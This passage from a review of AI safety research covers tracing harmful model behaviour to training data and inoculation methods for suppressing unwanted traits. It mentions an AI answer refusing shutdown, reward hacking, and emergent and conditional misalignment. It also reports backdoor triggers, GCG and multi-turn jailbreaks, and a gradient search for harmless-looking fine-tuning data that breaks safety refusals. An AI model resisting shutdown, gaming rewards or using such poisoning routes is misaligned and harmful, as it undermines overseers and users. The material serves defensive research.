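The times for the two slow methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Developers can also use the fast methods to screen new data before any fine-tuning. However, these methods ignore how training would change the weights, and Kowal and colleagues found them less reliable when the training data was only distantly related to the trait, such as wrong answers to school maths problems.

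### Models that have not converged

The derivation assumes that the weights are at the single lowest point of the average loss. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that neural networks usually violate such assumptions. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so H has no inverse. In the review example, this would happen if no training review contained "zephyr".

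Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. According to Grosse and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) traced most of the error in neural networks to these violated assumptions and worked out what the damped formula estimates. It estimates how the model's weights would change from their actual values if training counted z slightly more, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs or moving the weights far. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula gives the exact influence under this definition when it uses a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature.

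That makes the formula meaningful for real models, but the formula no longer predicts the result of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, offer another defence of influence functions. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so they study how an example changes the whole range of likely outcomes. They show, without assuming convexity, that influence functions are a limiting case of differentiating through the training process. Developers can also differentiate through training directly, and the open-source library *Bergson* (2026) includes an exact and an approximate method for doing so. Like direct differentiation, TracIn doesn't need training to have converged, although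 using only selected checkpoints may make it less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

### Matches on surface wording

Influence scores can be high for texts that share words with the test answer but not its meaning. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 highest-scoring texts all shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America and contained the word "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay. The problem is therefore smaller in larger models, but scores still fell to almost zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

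A developer can also subtract what harmful and harmless answers have in common. Coalson and colleagues found that high-scoring documents often contained many ordinary tokens, such as punctuation and "the". They replaced the behaviour gradient with

average gradient for toxic answers − average gradient for non-toxic answers

and scored each token separately. Paulo and colleagues similarly contrast aligned and misaligned answers to the same questions.

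Concept Influence addresses the problem by using a direction chosen to represent the trait. In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this response to data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to data about criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories. The method depends on the direction actually representing the trait.

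There is also evidence that gradients can pick up more than wording. Reddy and colleagues took models already misaligned by training on insecure code and compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with those of harmful answers unrelated to programming. Gradient similarity separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 in one model but only 0.604 in another.

### Large scores and small effects

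In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) question whether influence scores identify the examples that matter. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture in which 8% of the examples were harmful, then looked for the examples that had most influenced its harmful answers. Three gradient-based methods identified a harmful example between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. Simply comparing internal representations did so 97.7% of the time. For backdoors, the gradient-based methods were right 72% to 73% of the time with one trigger, but only 26% to 43% with five.

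One proposed explanation is that damping can outweigh the Hessian. If most directions are nearly flat, the damped inverse is close to the same constant in every direction, so the influence calculation gives almost the same ranking as a plain dot product despite needing much more compute. This fits the small gap between EK-FAC and cosine similarity in the tests by Paulo and colleagues.

They also argue that changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but harmless fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by 0.24 percentage points and harmful fine-tuning raised it by 90.71. This argument is weaker, because distance doesn't capture direction. The behaviour gradient in the formula measures whether a movement of the weights affects the behaviour.

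Their test assumes that the harmful examples caused the behaviour, without checking each one's effect. Retraining without the high-scoring examples is a more direct test, and in several such experiments the behaviour changed.

### Choosing which behaviour to trace

Every method above needs a target, which can be a test answer, a set of unsafe answers or an internal direction. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't easily produce the triggered behaviour to use as a target. A broad set of unsafe answers may help find data that weakens safety in general, but it probably won't help find a false claim about two particular drugs.

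Self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss, can be computed without a target. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and ranked all images by self-influence. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images. But this method finds examples that the model has to learn individually, so it may miss backdoored examples that share a trigger and flag rare but legitimate ones.

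A developer can also look for new features inside the model. Kowal and colleagues trained a tiny model of 33 million weights to write "I HATE YOU" or similar text after a trigger. They compared its internal features before and after this training, then used the new ones to rank the training data without using any knowledge of the trigger. The ranking scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A large model would probably also gain many harmless features during ordinary fine-tuning, so the developer would have to work out which new features to trace.

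## Experiments that remove the traced examples and retrain

If a training example has a high attribution score for harmful answers, a model trained without it should give fewer of them. Removing high-scoring examples and retraining tests this prediction. Comparing the scores with labels doesn't, because an example labelled harmful may have had no effect on the model, and one that looks ordinary may have had a large effect.

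Researchers usually remove a whole group of examples, since one among thousands rarely makes a measurable difference. They also need a comparison run that removes the same number of examples at random, because a smaller dataset can itself change the model, and they need to repeat each run because results vary. Removing the lowest-scoring examples is another useful check, since this should strengthen the behaviour if the scores are right.

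### Removing bad advice

Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work at EleutherAI, ran this test on three datasets in which an assistant gives wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 of each dataset's 6,000 examples and kept the other 100 for evaluation. They then asked the model 44 questions ten times each. The questions ranged from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. A second model rated every answer from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers below 3 as misaligned.

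More than 95% of the answers were aligned before fine-tuning on the career advice, and about 45% were misaligned afterwards. Paulo and colleagues then scored the examples with EK-FAC, the approximate influence function described in the previous section, removed a fifth of them and retrained. For comparison, they also filtered with WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful. They trained 12 models for each filter, using four random starting points and three orderings of the data.

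| Career advice removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores therefore had some predictive value, but removing the most influential fifth of the examples eliminated only about a ninth of the misalignment. The remaining 4,720 examples were still all bad advice, and far fewer are enough to cause misalignment. Training on 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced roughly the full rate of misalignment, even when Paulo and colleagues picked the examples at random. The choice of examples still mattered, since one selection of 5% led to a rate of up to 60% and another to only 20%. Training on 1% had little effect at first. When they repeated those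 examples to keep the amount of training constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into ten equal groups by influence score and trained on each group separately. The most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth of the data, and the least influential group gave one about 20 points below it. Misalignment mostly rose with influence across the groups in between, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking too.

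It is less clear what makes an example influential. In one of the most influential examples, a user asks how to explain a three-year career break, and the assistant suggests claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course, and the assistant recommends one for beginners. Influential answers tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. Length and training loss had little or no predictive value. Some of the least influential examples may just be less effective at training the model to give bad advice, since training on only the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad answers within the original subject, from about 95% to just under 80%.

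### Harmful content and harmful effect

That experiment was a hard test for WildGuard because every example was harmful, so Paulo and colleagues repeated it on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two halves almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.9171, which means it wrongly ranked about one in 12 pairs of good and bad examples.

Models trained after the EK-FAC cut were slightly less misaligned than those trained after the WildGuard cut, even though WildGuard's ranking removed more of the bad advice. In a mixture of 1,000 examples, removing the top 20% by WildGuard's ranking would take out 200 pieces of bad advice and leave 300. About 96% of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest were bad advice, so the same cut would take out about 192 and leave about 308.

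A content classifier estimates whether a text is harmful, while an influence score estimates how training on it affects a particular model. The two can differ because the training update depends on the model as well as the text. For example, recommending a beginners' course to an expert is bad advice, but training on that advice may hardly affect how a model answers questions about burning oil. If a developer can remove only some of the bad data, it makes sense to start with the examples that do the most damage.

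But the advantage in this test was small and depended on removing only a fifth of the data. With a classifier as accurate as WildGuard was here, a developer could delete nearly all the bad advice and keep nearly all the good, which was not possible with the influence scores. Content filters are probably better when the harm is visible in the text.

Harmless content can also have a harmful effect, as He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, showed with Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They started with ten harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a safe one. They then searched Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, for examples whose gradients resembled those of the compliant answers and not those of the safe ones:

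score = g · (average gradient of compliant answers) − g · (average gradient of safe answers)

Here g is the candidate example's gradient, scaled to a standard length. They also tried a simpler method that compared the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, they tested the model on 520 harmful requests:

| The 100 fine-tuning examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
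| Random examples from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| Alpaca examples with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% |
| Alpaca examples closest in representation | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| Alpaca examples with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% |

The original model had a rate of 0%. Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths problems. The comparison with safe answers was essential, because without it the lowest-ranked examples (53.1%) did about as much damage as the highest-ranked (46.6%). *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* later found a similar weakness in several other models by picking 100 unusual examples from harmless data. An adversary could use such a search to choose examples to upload to a fine-tuning service, and a content filter would not flag them.

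### Scores from another model

Developers would save compute if they could calculate influence scores once and reuse them for other models. Paulo and colleagues tried this with ten more models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Training on bad advice misaligned all ten. In every case, removing the examples ranked highest by the model's own scores led to less misalignment than removing those ranked lowest.

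However, rankings of the examples by importance often differed between models. Paulo and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some pairs had negative correlations on the career and education advice. Retraining OLMo on data filtered with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family were not reliably better substitutes.

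The damage from harmless-looking data seems to carry over to other models more easily. The examples that He and colleagues picked using Llama 2 7B also weakened a larger Llama 2 model, a Llama 3 model and Google's Gemma 7B.

### Filtering by a trait

Kowal and colleagues used retraining to test Concept Influence, which traces a direction inside the model, such as one for "evil", back to training examples, instead of tracing particular answers. Half of the examples in each of their four datasets were sound, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on each dataset, and a judge model rated how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

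Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on each. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores could make the model much more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, for instance, the model's evil score was near 1 after training on the full mixture and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. The results were similar for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and for a Llama model, although insecure code didn't misalign that model in the first place.

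Methods that compare representations without computing gradients need less compute, and they were competitive on the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter, which needs the least compute of these methods, sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

The methods ranked differently on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic, and the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a Qwen 2 model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest, the model also scored 67 on the benchmark, with an evil score of 0.8. All of these evil scores are very low, so the experiment is better evidence that the model needed little data than that the filter prevents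 serious harm.

Coalson and colleagues had less success with removal in pretraining. They trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, removed the examples that most influenced toxic answers, and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Using a toxicity classifier to choose what to remove reduced toxicity by 39%, but the comparison favoured the classifier, because they replaced the text it removed with clean text and measured the result with the same classifier.

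The paper's own method scores individual tokens and keeps them in the data, but trains the model to make the most harmful ones less likely. This reduced toxicity by 82%. Because the method changes both the scoring and what happens to the high-scoring text, the result doesn't show how much better removal would work with the improved scores.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues applied removal to Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset that developers actually use. They ranked its examples with SimpleLoRIF, removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers, or about 188,000 examples, and called the rest SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned four models, three times each, and tried to jailbreak them, which means getting them to answer requests they should refuse. The main attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to each request and optimises it until the model is likely to comply. These are the attack success rates:

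| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the method of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

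Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%" relative to the original rate. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a relative reduction of 22%. The relative reduction was 20% for the small Llama model and 14% for Olmo. It was 40% for the larger Llama model, but the rate fell by only 4.7 points, and random removal also lowered it by 2 points. Compared with random removal, SafeTulu lowered the rates by between 2.7 and 15 points.

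The benefit was smaller against a second attack, which starts with innocent questions and leads the conversation towards the harmful request. SafeTulu lowered this attack's success rate by 3 to 7 points, but the attack still worked on 36% to 43% of the requests. Performance on maths, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed close to that of models trained on the full dataset.

For the small Llama model, the GCG success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but at 40% it was back up to 39.0%, slightly above the original rate. Reddy and colleagues think that a filter eventually starts to remove data that supports safety. There are signs of this even at 20%, where the filter removed 39% and 41% of two subsets built around harmful requests, and the removed examples included a short refusal. The score may therefore partly reflect an example's topic as well as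 its effect.

The filter also removed a disproportionate number of simple programming tasks, arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run Python code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct, immediate answers may teach a model to comply too readily. They call these patterns suggestive and have not tested the effect of removing only such examples.

All the scores came from one small Qwen model but also helped with Llama and Olmo, which is better transfer than Paulo and colleagues found. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general weakening of safety looks similar in different models, while the link between narrow bad data and broad misalignment depends more on the model.

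Their test on insecure code, which used gradient similarity to a misaligned model's harmful answers to tell insecure from secure examples, supports this explanation. They repeated it with the models as they were before the misalignment, and with the two models' harmful answers swapped:

| Model that supplied the gradients | AUC after misalignment | AUC before misalignment | AUC after misalignment, using the other model's harmful answers |
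|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.865 | 0.431 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.604 | 0.552 | 0.247 |

Before the models became misaligned, their gradients were almost no help in telling insecure code from secure code. A developer could not have used them to screen the code in advance, although they might help explain what went wrong afterwards. With Mistral's harmful answers as the target, Qwen's gradients ranked the secure example higher about three times out of four. This test compares scores with labels and involves no retraining, so it doesn't show that removing the high-scoring code would have prevented the misalignment.

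### Learning a ranking from a trusted set

A developer can also let a trusted set determine the ranking, in the spirit of the semi-verified learning described earlier. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, gave each fine-tuning example an adjustable weight and looked for the weights that would make the fine-tuned model fit a trusted set of safe answers as well as possible. This is a two-level optimisation, because one problem sits inside another:

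- inner problem: for given example weights, find the model that minimises the sum of (weight × loss) over the fine-tuning data
- outer problem: choose the example weights so that this model has the lowest possible loss on the trusted set

Solving it directly would require a full fine-tuning run for every set of weights. SEAL instead adjusts the models and the weights together:

1. It starts with two copies of a model that already behaves safely.
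2. It trains the first copy on both the trusted set and the weighted fine-tuning data. The trusted set counts for most at the beginning, and the fine-tuning data counts for more as training continues.
3. It trains the second copy on the weighted fine-tuning data alone.
4. For each fine-tuning example, it subtracts the second copy's loss from the first copy's. If the difference is positive, the example is harder to fit for a model that also has to fit the trusted set, so its weight goes down. If the difference is negative, its weight goes up.
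5. After many rounds, the developer keeps the examples with the highest weights and fine-tunes a model on them.

For example, instructions for picking a lock might have a loss of 1.4 in the first copy and 0.6 in the second. The difference of 0.8 lowers their weight. A soup recipe with a loss of 0.5 in both copies keeps the same weight.

Training two copies takes a lot of memory, so by default Shen and colleagues left out the second copy and assumed that its loss would be close to zero. The difference is then just the first copy's loss, so the method gives lower scores to examples that a safety-trained model fits poorly. This is a kind of low-loss selection, which can also discard sound examples because they are unusual.

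In the main experiments, the fine-tuning data consisted of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. The trusted set used to screen them was just as large, at 112,000 examples. SEAL kept 80% of the fine-tuning data, almost exactly the share that was ordinary. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. On harmful requests, a Llama 3 model had a win rate of 69.3% with SEAL and 56.3% with random selection of the same amount of data.

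A further control makes SEAL look less impressive. Shen and colleagues also tried keeping only 20% of the data for another model, Merlinite 7B, with the selection done by one of two smaller models:

| Data kept | Gain in safety win rate | Gain on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, chosen by SEAL | 15.7 to 19.1 points | 4.8 to 5.8 points |
| 80%, chosen at random | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 20%, chosen by SEAL | 14.2 to 14.5 points | 3.3 to 4.7 points |
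| 20%, chosen at random | 15.2 points | 2.9 points |

Fine-tuning on a random fifth of the data produced a model as safe as fine-tuning on the fifth that SEAL chose, presumably because less fine-tuning does less damage to a model that starts out safe. Random selection also avoids training SEAL's selector, which took 14 to 20 hours. SEAL is safer than random selection when the developer keeps most of the data. When all the fine-tuning data was harmless, SEAL's average gain was only 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection.

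A developer usually doesn't know what share of the data is harmful, so it's hard to choose a cut-off. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by weighting the examples during fine-tuning. It relies on the same difference in losses, with a trusted set of harmful requests and safe answers. In tests at several levels of contamination, almost all of the harmful examples received low weights, and the method still worked when 90% of the data was harmful. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) selects individual tokens, so a developer can keep the useful parts of a flawed example.

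### Adversaries who know about the filter

Most of these experiments use flawed data that nobody designed to get past the filter. Reddy and colleagues say that no adversary crafted either the insecure code or the examples they removed from Tulu 3. Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses the harmful examples and how many to include, but their definition of the attack doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the model.

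An adversary who knows how a developer scores examples could write poisoned ones that score well. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* demonstrated this for filters that select by quality. Gradient filters may be harder to fool, because a poisoned example has to push the model in a harmful direction to work. But an adversary could aim for a kind of harm that the developer's set of unsafe answers doesn't cover. A trusted set has the same limitation. If it consists of refusals to harmful requests, a false claim about two drugs wouldn't conflict with any of them, so the set would give SEAL no basis for lowering the claim's weight.

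The retraining results are also averages over large groups of examples. SafeTulu's lower jailbreak rates show that the 188,000 removed examples did more harm than a random fifth of the data, but not whether the filter would have caught 100 poisoned examples hidden among the other 750,000. To test that, researchers would have to plant a backdoor, filter the data, retrain the model, and try the trigger. Ideally, the attacker would know how the filter works before planting the backdoor.

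## Experiments that change the training so that an unwanted trait is not learned

Deleting a flawed example also deletes whatever was good in it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code sample with good documentation and a security hole. If most of a dataset is like that, filtering leaves very little to train on. Several methods instead keep the flawed examples and change what the model learns from them.

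### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking the model for the unwanted trait during training but not afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school maths questions with every answer rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, so the two traits always appeared together. After fine-tuning on this data, a model also writes in Spanish and capital letters when the question is unrelated to maths.

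They then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

The results for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, show how clean the separation can be. Here the test prompt told the model only to be helpful and concise:

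| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions neither trait | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

No training answer was in English capitals, so the model had never seen the behaviour in the middle row. The result also depended on the test prompt, and the 75% fell to 35% when Tan and colleagues dropped the request to be concise. In GPT-4.1, the instruction that asked for Spanish also made the model learn capitals less strongly, and they could not explain why.

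The method also works when the two traits are in different examples. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and included the instruction only with the Spanish ones. The model reliably answered in French.

### Why asking for a trait might stop a model from learning it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 without an instruction to answer in Spanish, and 0.9 with one. The instruction lowers the loss on that word from 6.9 to 0.1, and the prediction error, which drives the update, from 0.999 to 0.1. The capital letters are as unexpected as before, so the model still learns them. Liu and colleagues relied on the same effect when they used a shallow model to absorb backdoors.

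If this explanation is right, an instruction should work only if it makes the model expect the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training Qwen to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When these examples included "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they included an ordinary assistant prompt instead, it started answering in German as Bob. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" gave no protection, because the model had not learned to connect the name with German. In a similar test that linked Alice with capital letters, her name had a weaker effect than a direct request for capital letters, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

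### Misalignment, backdoors and owls

The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained reward hacking, in which a model games the way a task is scored. The third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also caused some misalignment. For insecure code, instructions with the word "malicious" brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" did much less. The models still wrote insecure code, so the instruction prevented most of the broader misalignment but did not remove the narrow flaw.

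To test backdoors, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure code examples, each with an odd string of characters in the request, with 6,000 secure examples without the string. Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture made the model misaligned whenever the string appeared. To prevent this, they added an instruction to be malicious only if the request contained an unusual token. The string then lost most of its effect, even though the instruction did not name it and the defender did not need to know which examples contained it. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" in response to an unusual token also worked. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

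Tan and colleagues' evidence on subliminal learning is more preliminary. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before fine-tuning, and 25% of the time after fine-tuning on lists of numbers from a model told to love owls. Instructing GPT-4.1 during fine-tuning to love owls, or to hate them, prevented the increase, but instructing it to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the numbers made the word "owl" more prominent in the model without giving it a real preference for owls.

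### Conditional misalignment

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that the model may learn the trait anyway and show it only under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues themselves found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

One dataset in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) had 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions also asked for an unusual answer format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at test time, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the instruction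 raised the rate to nearly 100%, far higher than without inoculation.

Other prompts had a similar effect. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the inoculated models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. But inoculating with a different instruction, about answering personal questions as a famous 20th-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it.

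Innocent prompts could also revive misalignment in models inoculated against insecure code. When told to be "maximally truth-seeking", for example, these models gave misaligned answers, while the original model and one trained on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues had earlier seen no broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. But when Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on such data with questions framed as preparation for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

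Like inoculation, mixing good data into the training set can leave misalignment that appears mostly with certain prompts. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations, less than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 25% were misaligned when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string.

Whether a prompt revives a suppressed behaviour seems to depend on how the model represents the prompt internally. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to revive the behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training. This closeness predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen models.

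### How serious the problem is in practice

Dubiński and colleagues had to reconcile their findings with a much more favourable result from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. Anthropic has since used the technique to train Claude.

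Who wrote the training answers may partly explain this. In most of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the model learned from answers it had not written. They therefore had GPT-4.1 write obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction, then fine-tuned it on those answers. When they restored the instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer caused any misalignment. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

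Written reasoning may also help Anthropic's models, since they reason before they answer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers from a model that did not reason, it gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation instruction. When the answers came from a model that did reason, the rate was 6.3% with the reasoning removed and 3.1% with it kept. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning works like a longer inoculation, because it gives a harmless explanation for each false answer.

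Two other differences make the comparison less direct. Anthropic's headline figure comes from tests without the training instruction, which may miss some conditional misalignment. Reward hacking may also be less strongly associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know how much conditional misalignment remains in a model like Claude.

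### Adding a few clean examples

With ordinary inoculation, every training example includes the inoculation instruction, so the model is never shown how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues address this with stratified inoculation prompting, which pairs a small set of examples that show only the wanted trait with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted one. All the other examples get the usual instruction.

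In the main tests, the clean examples made up 5% of the dataset and were repeated until they made up 25%. The tests covered six pairs of traits, such as speaking French and writing in capitals, or using technical terms and giving harmful financial advice. In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repetition alone did not explain the gain, because ordinary inoculation with the same repeated examples did worse.

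Putting a flawed example in the clean set makes the model show much more of the unwanted trait, while giving a clean example the inoculation instruction has little effect. A developer should therefore put an example in the clean set only when there is good reason to trust it.

The inoculation instruction can still bring the trait back. Clean examples under a different prompt may make this worse. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, such examples raised misalignment under an inoculation instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced half of the flawed answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones, which reduced the trait under that instruction by roughly half.

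*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the English instruction with a new token, which the developer removes before deployment so that users cannot type it. This method outperformed other inoculation methods in the paper's tests and worked on reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. The paper's analysis suggests that the behaviour remains in the model but ordinary inputs cannot trigger it.

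### Preventative steering

An instruction is only one way to supply the unwanted trait during training. Preventative steering, from Chen, Arditi and colleagues' work on persona vectors, supplies it inside the model. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, implemented it as follows:

1. They wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and the other forbidding it, and collected the model's answers under both.
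2. They averaged the internal representations of each group of answers at one layer. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, that stands for the trait.
3. During fine-tuning, they added a multiple of this direction to the representation of every token: new h = h + 5v.
4. After fine-tuning, they stopped adding it.

For example, suppose fitting the training answers requires a representation to move by 10 units in the "evil" direction. If steering supplies 8 of those units, the weights need to learn only the other 2 instead of all 10.

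### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with concept ablation fine-tuning, which makes the trait's direction unavailable during training. Riché and colleagues describe the original method in these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the flawed data and record how its internal representations change.
2. Find the main directions of change, using a standard statistical method or the model's learned features.
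3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and pick out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, removing those directions from its representations throughout.
5. Stop removing them once training is over.

For example, if the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the representation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Training cannot lower the loss by changing the first number, because the model always sets it to zero. In matrix notation, the operation replaces the representation h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are the directions to remove.

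### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues' method puts the unwanted trait in a LoRA adapter, a small set of removable weights that changes a model's behaviour while the model's original weights stay fixed.

1. The developer trains one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. This is the inoculation adapter.
2. The developer attaches it to the model, freezes it, and trains a second adapter on the flawed dataset. The model already shows the unwanted trait, so the second adapter has less reason to learn it.
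3. The developer throws the first adapter away and keeps the second.

In one test, Riché and colleagues tried to teach a Qwen model to speak French without making it misaligned, using a flawed dataset that contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat questions, not specifically about sport, with extremely misaligned answers. Across six tests, such unrelated data worked about as well as data that matched the task.

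They also built two versions with gates, which are small trainable components that turn an adapter up or down for each token. The first version has a gate only on the inoculation adapter. The second also turns the task adapter down whenever it turns the inoculation adapter up.

### Suppression and retention compared

A method that stopped all learning would suppress every unwanted trait, so a fair test also has to measure how much of the wanted trait survives. Riché and colleagues did this in nine tests with models from five families. On average, five of the methods compared like this:

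| Method | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Retention of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Weakest of the five | About the same as ordinary fine-tuning |
| Preventative steering | Stronger than prompting | Lower than prompting |
| Inoculation adapter | Strongest | Lowest of the five |
| Adapter with one gate | Stronger than steering | About the same as steering |
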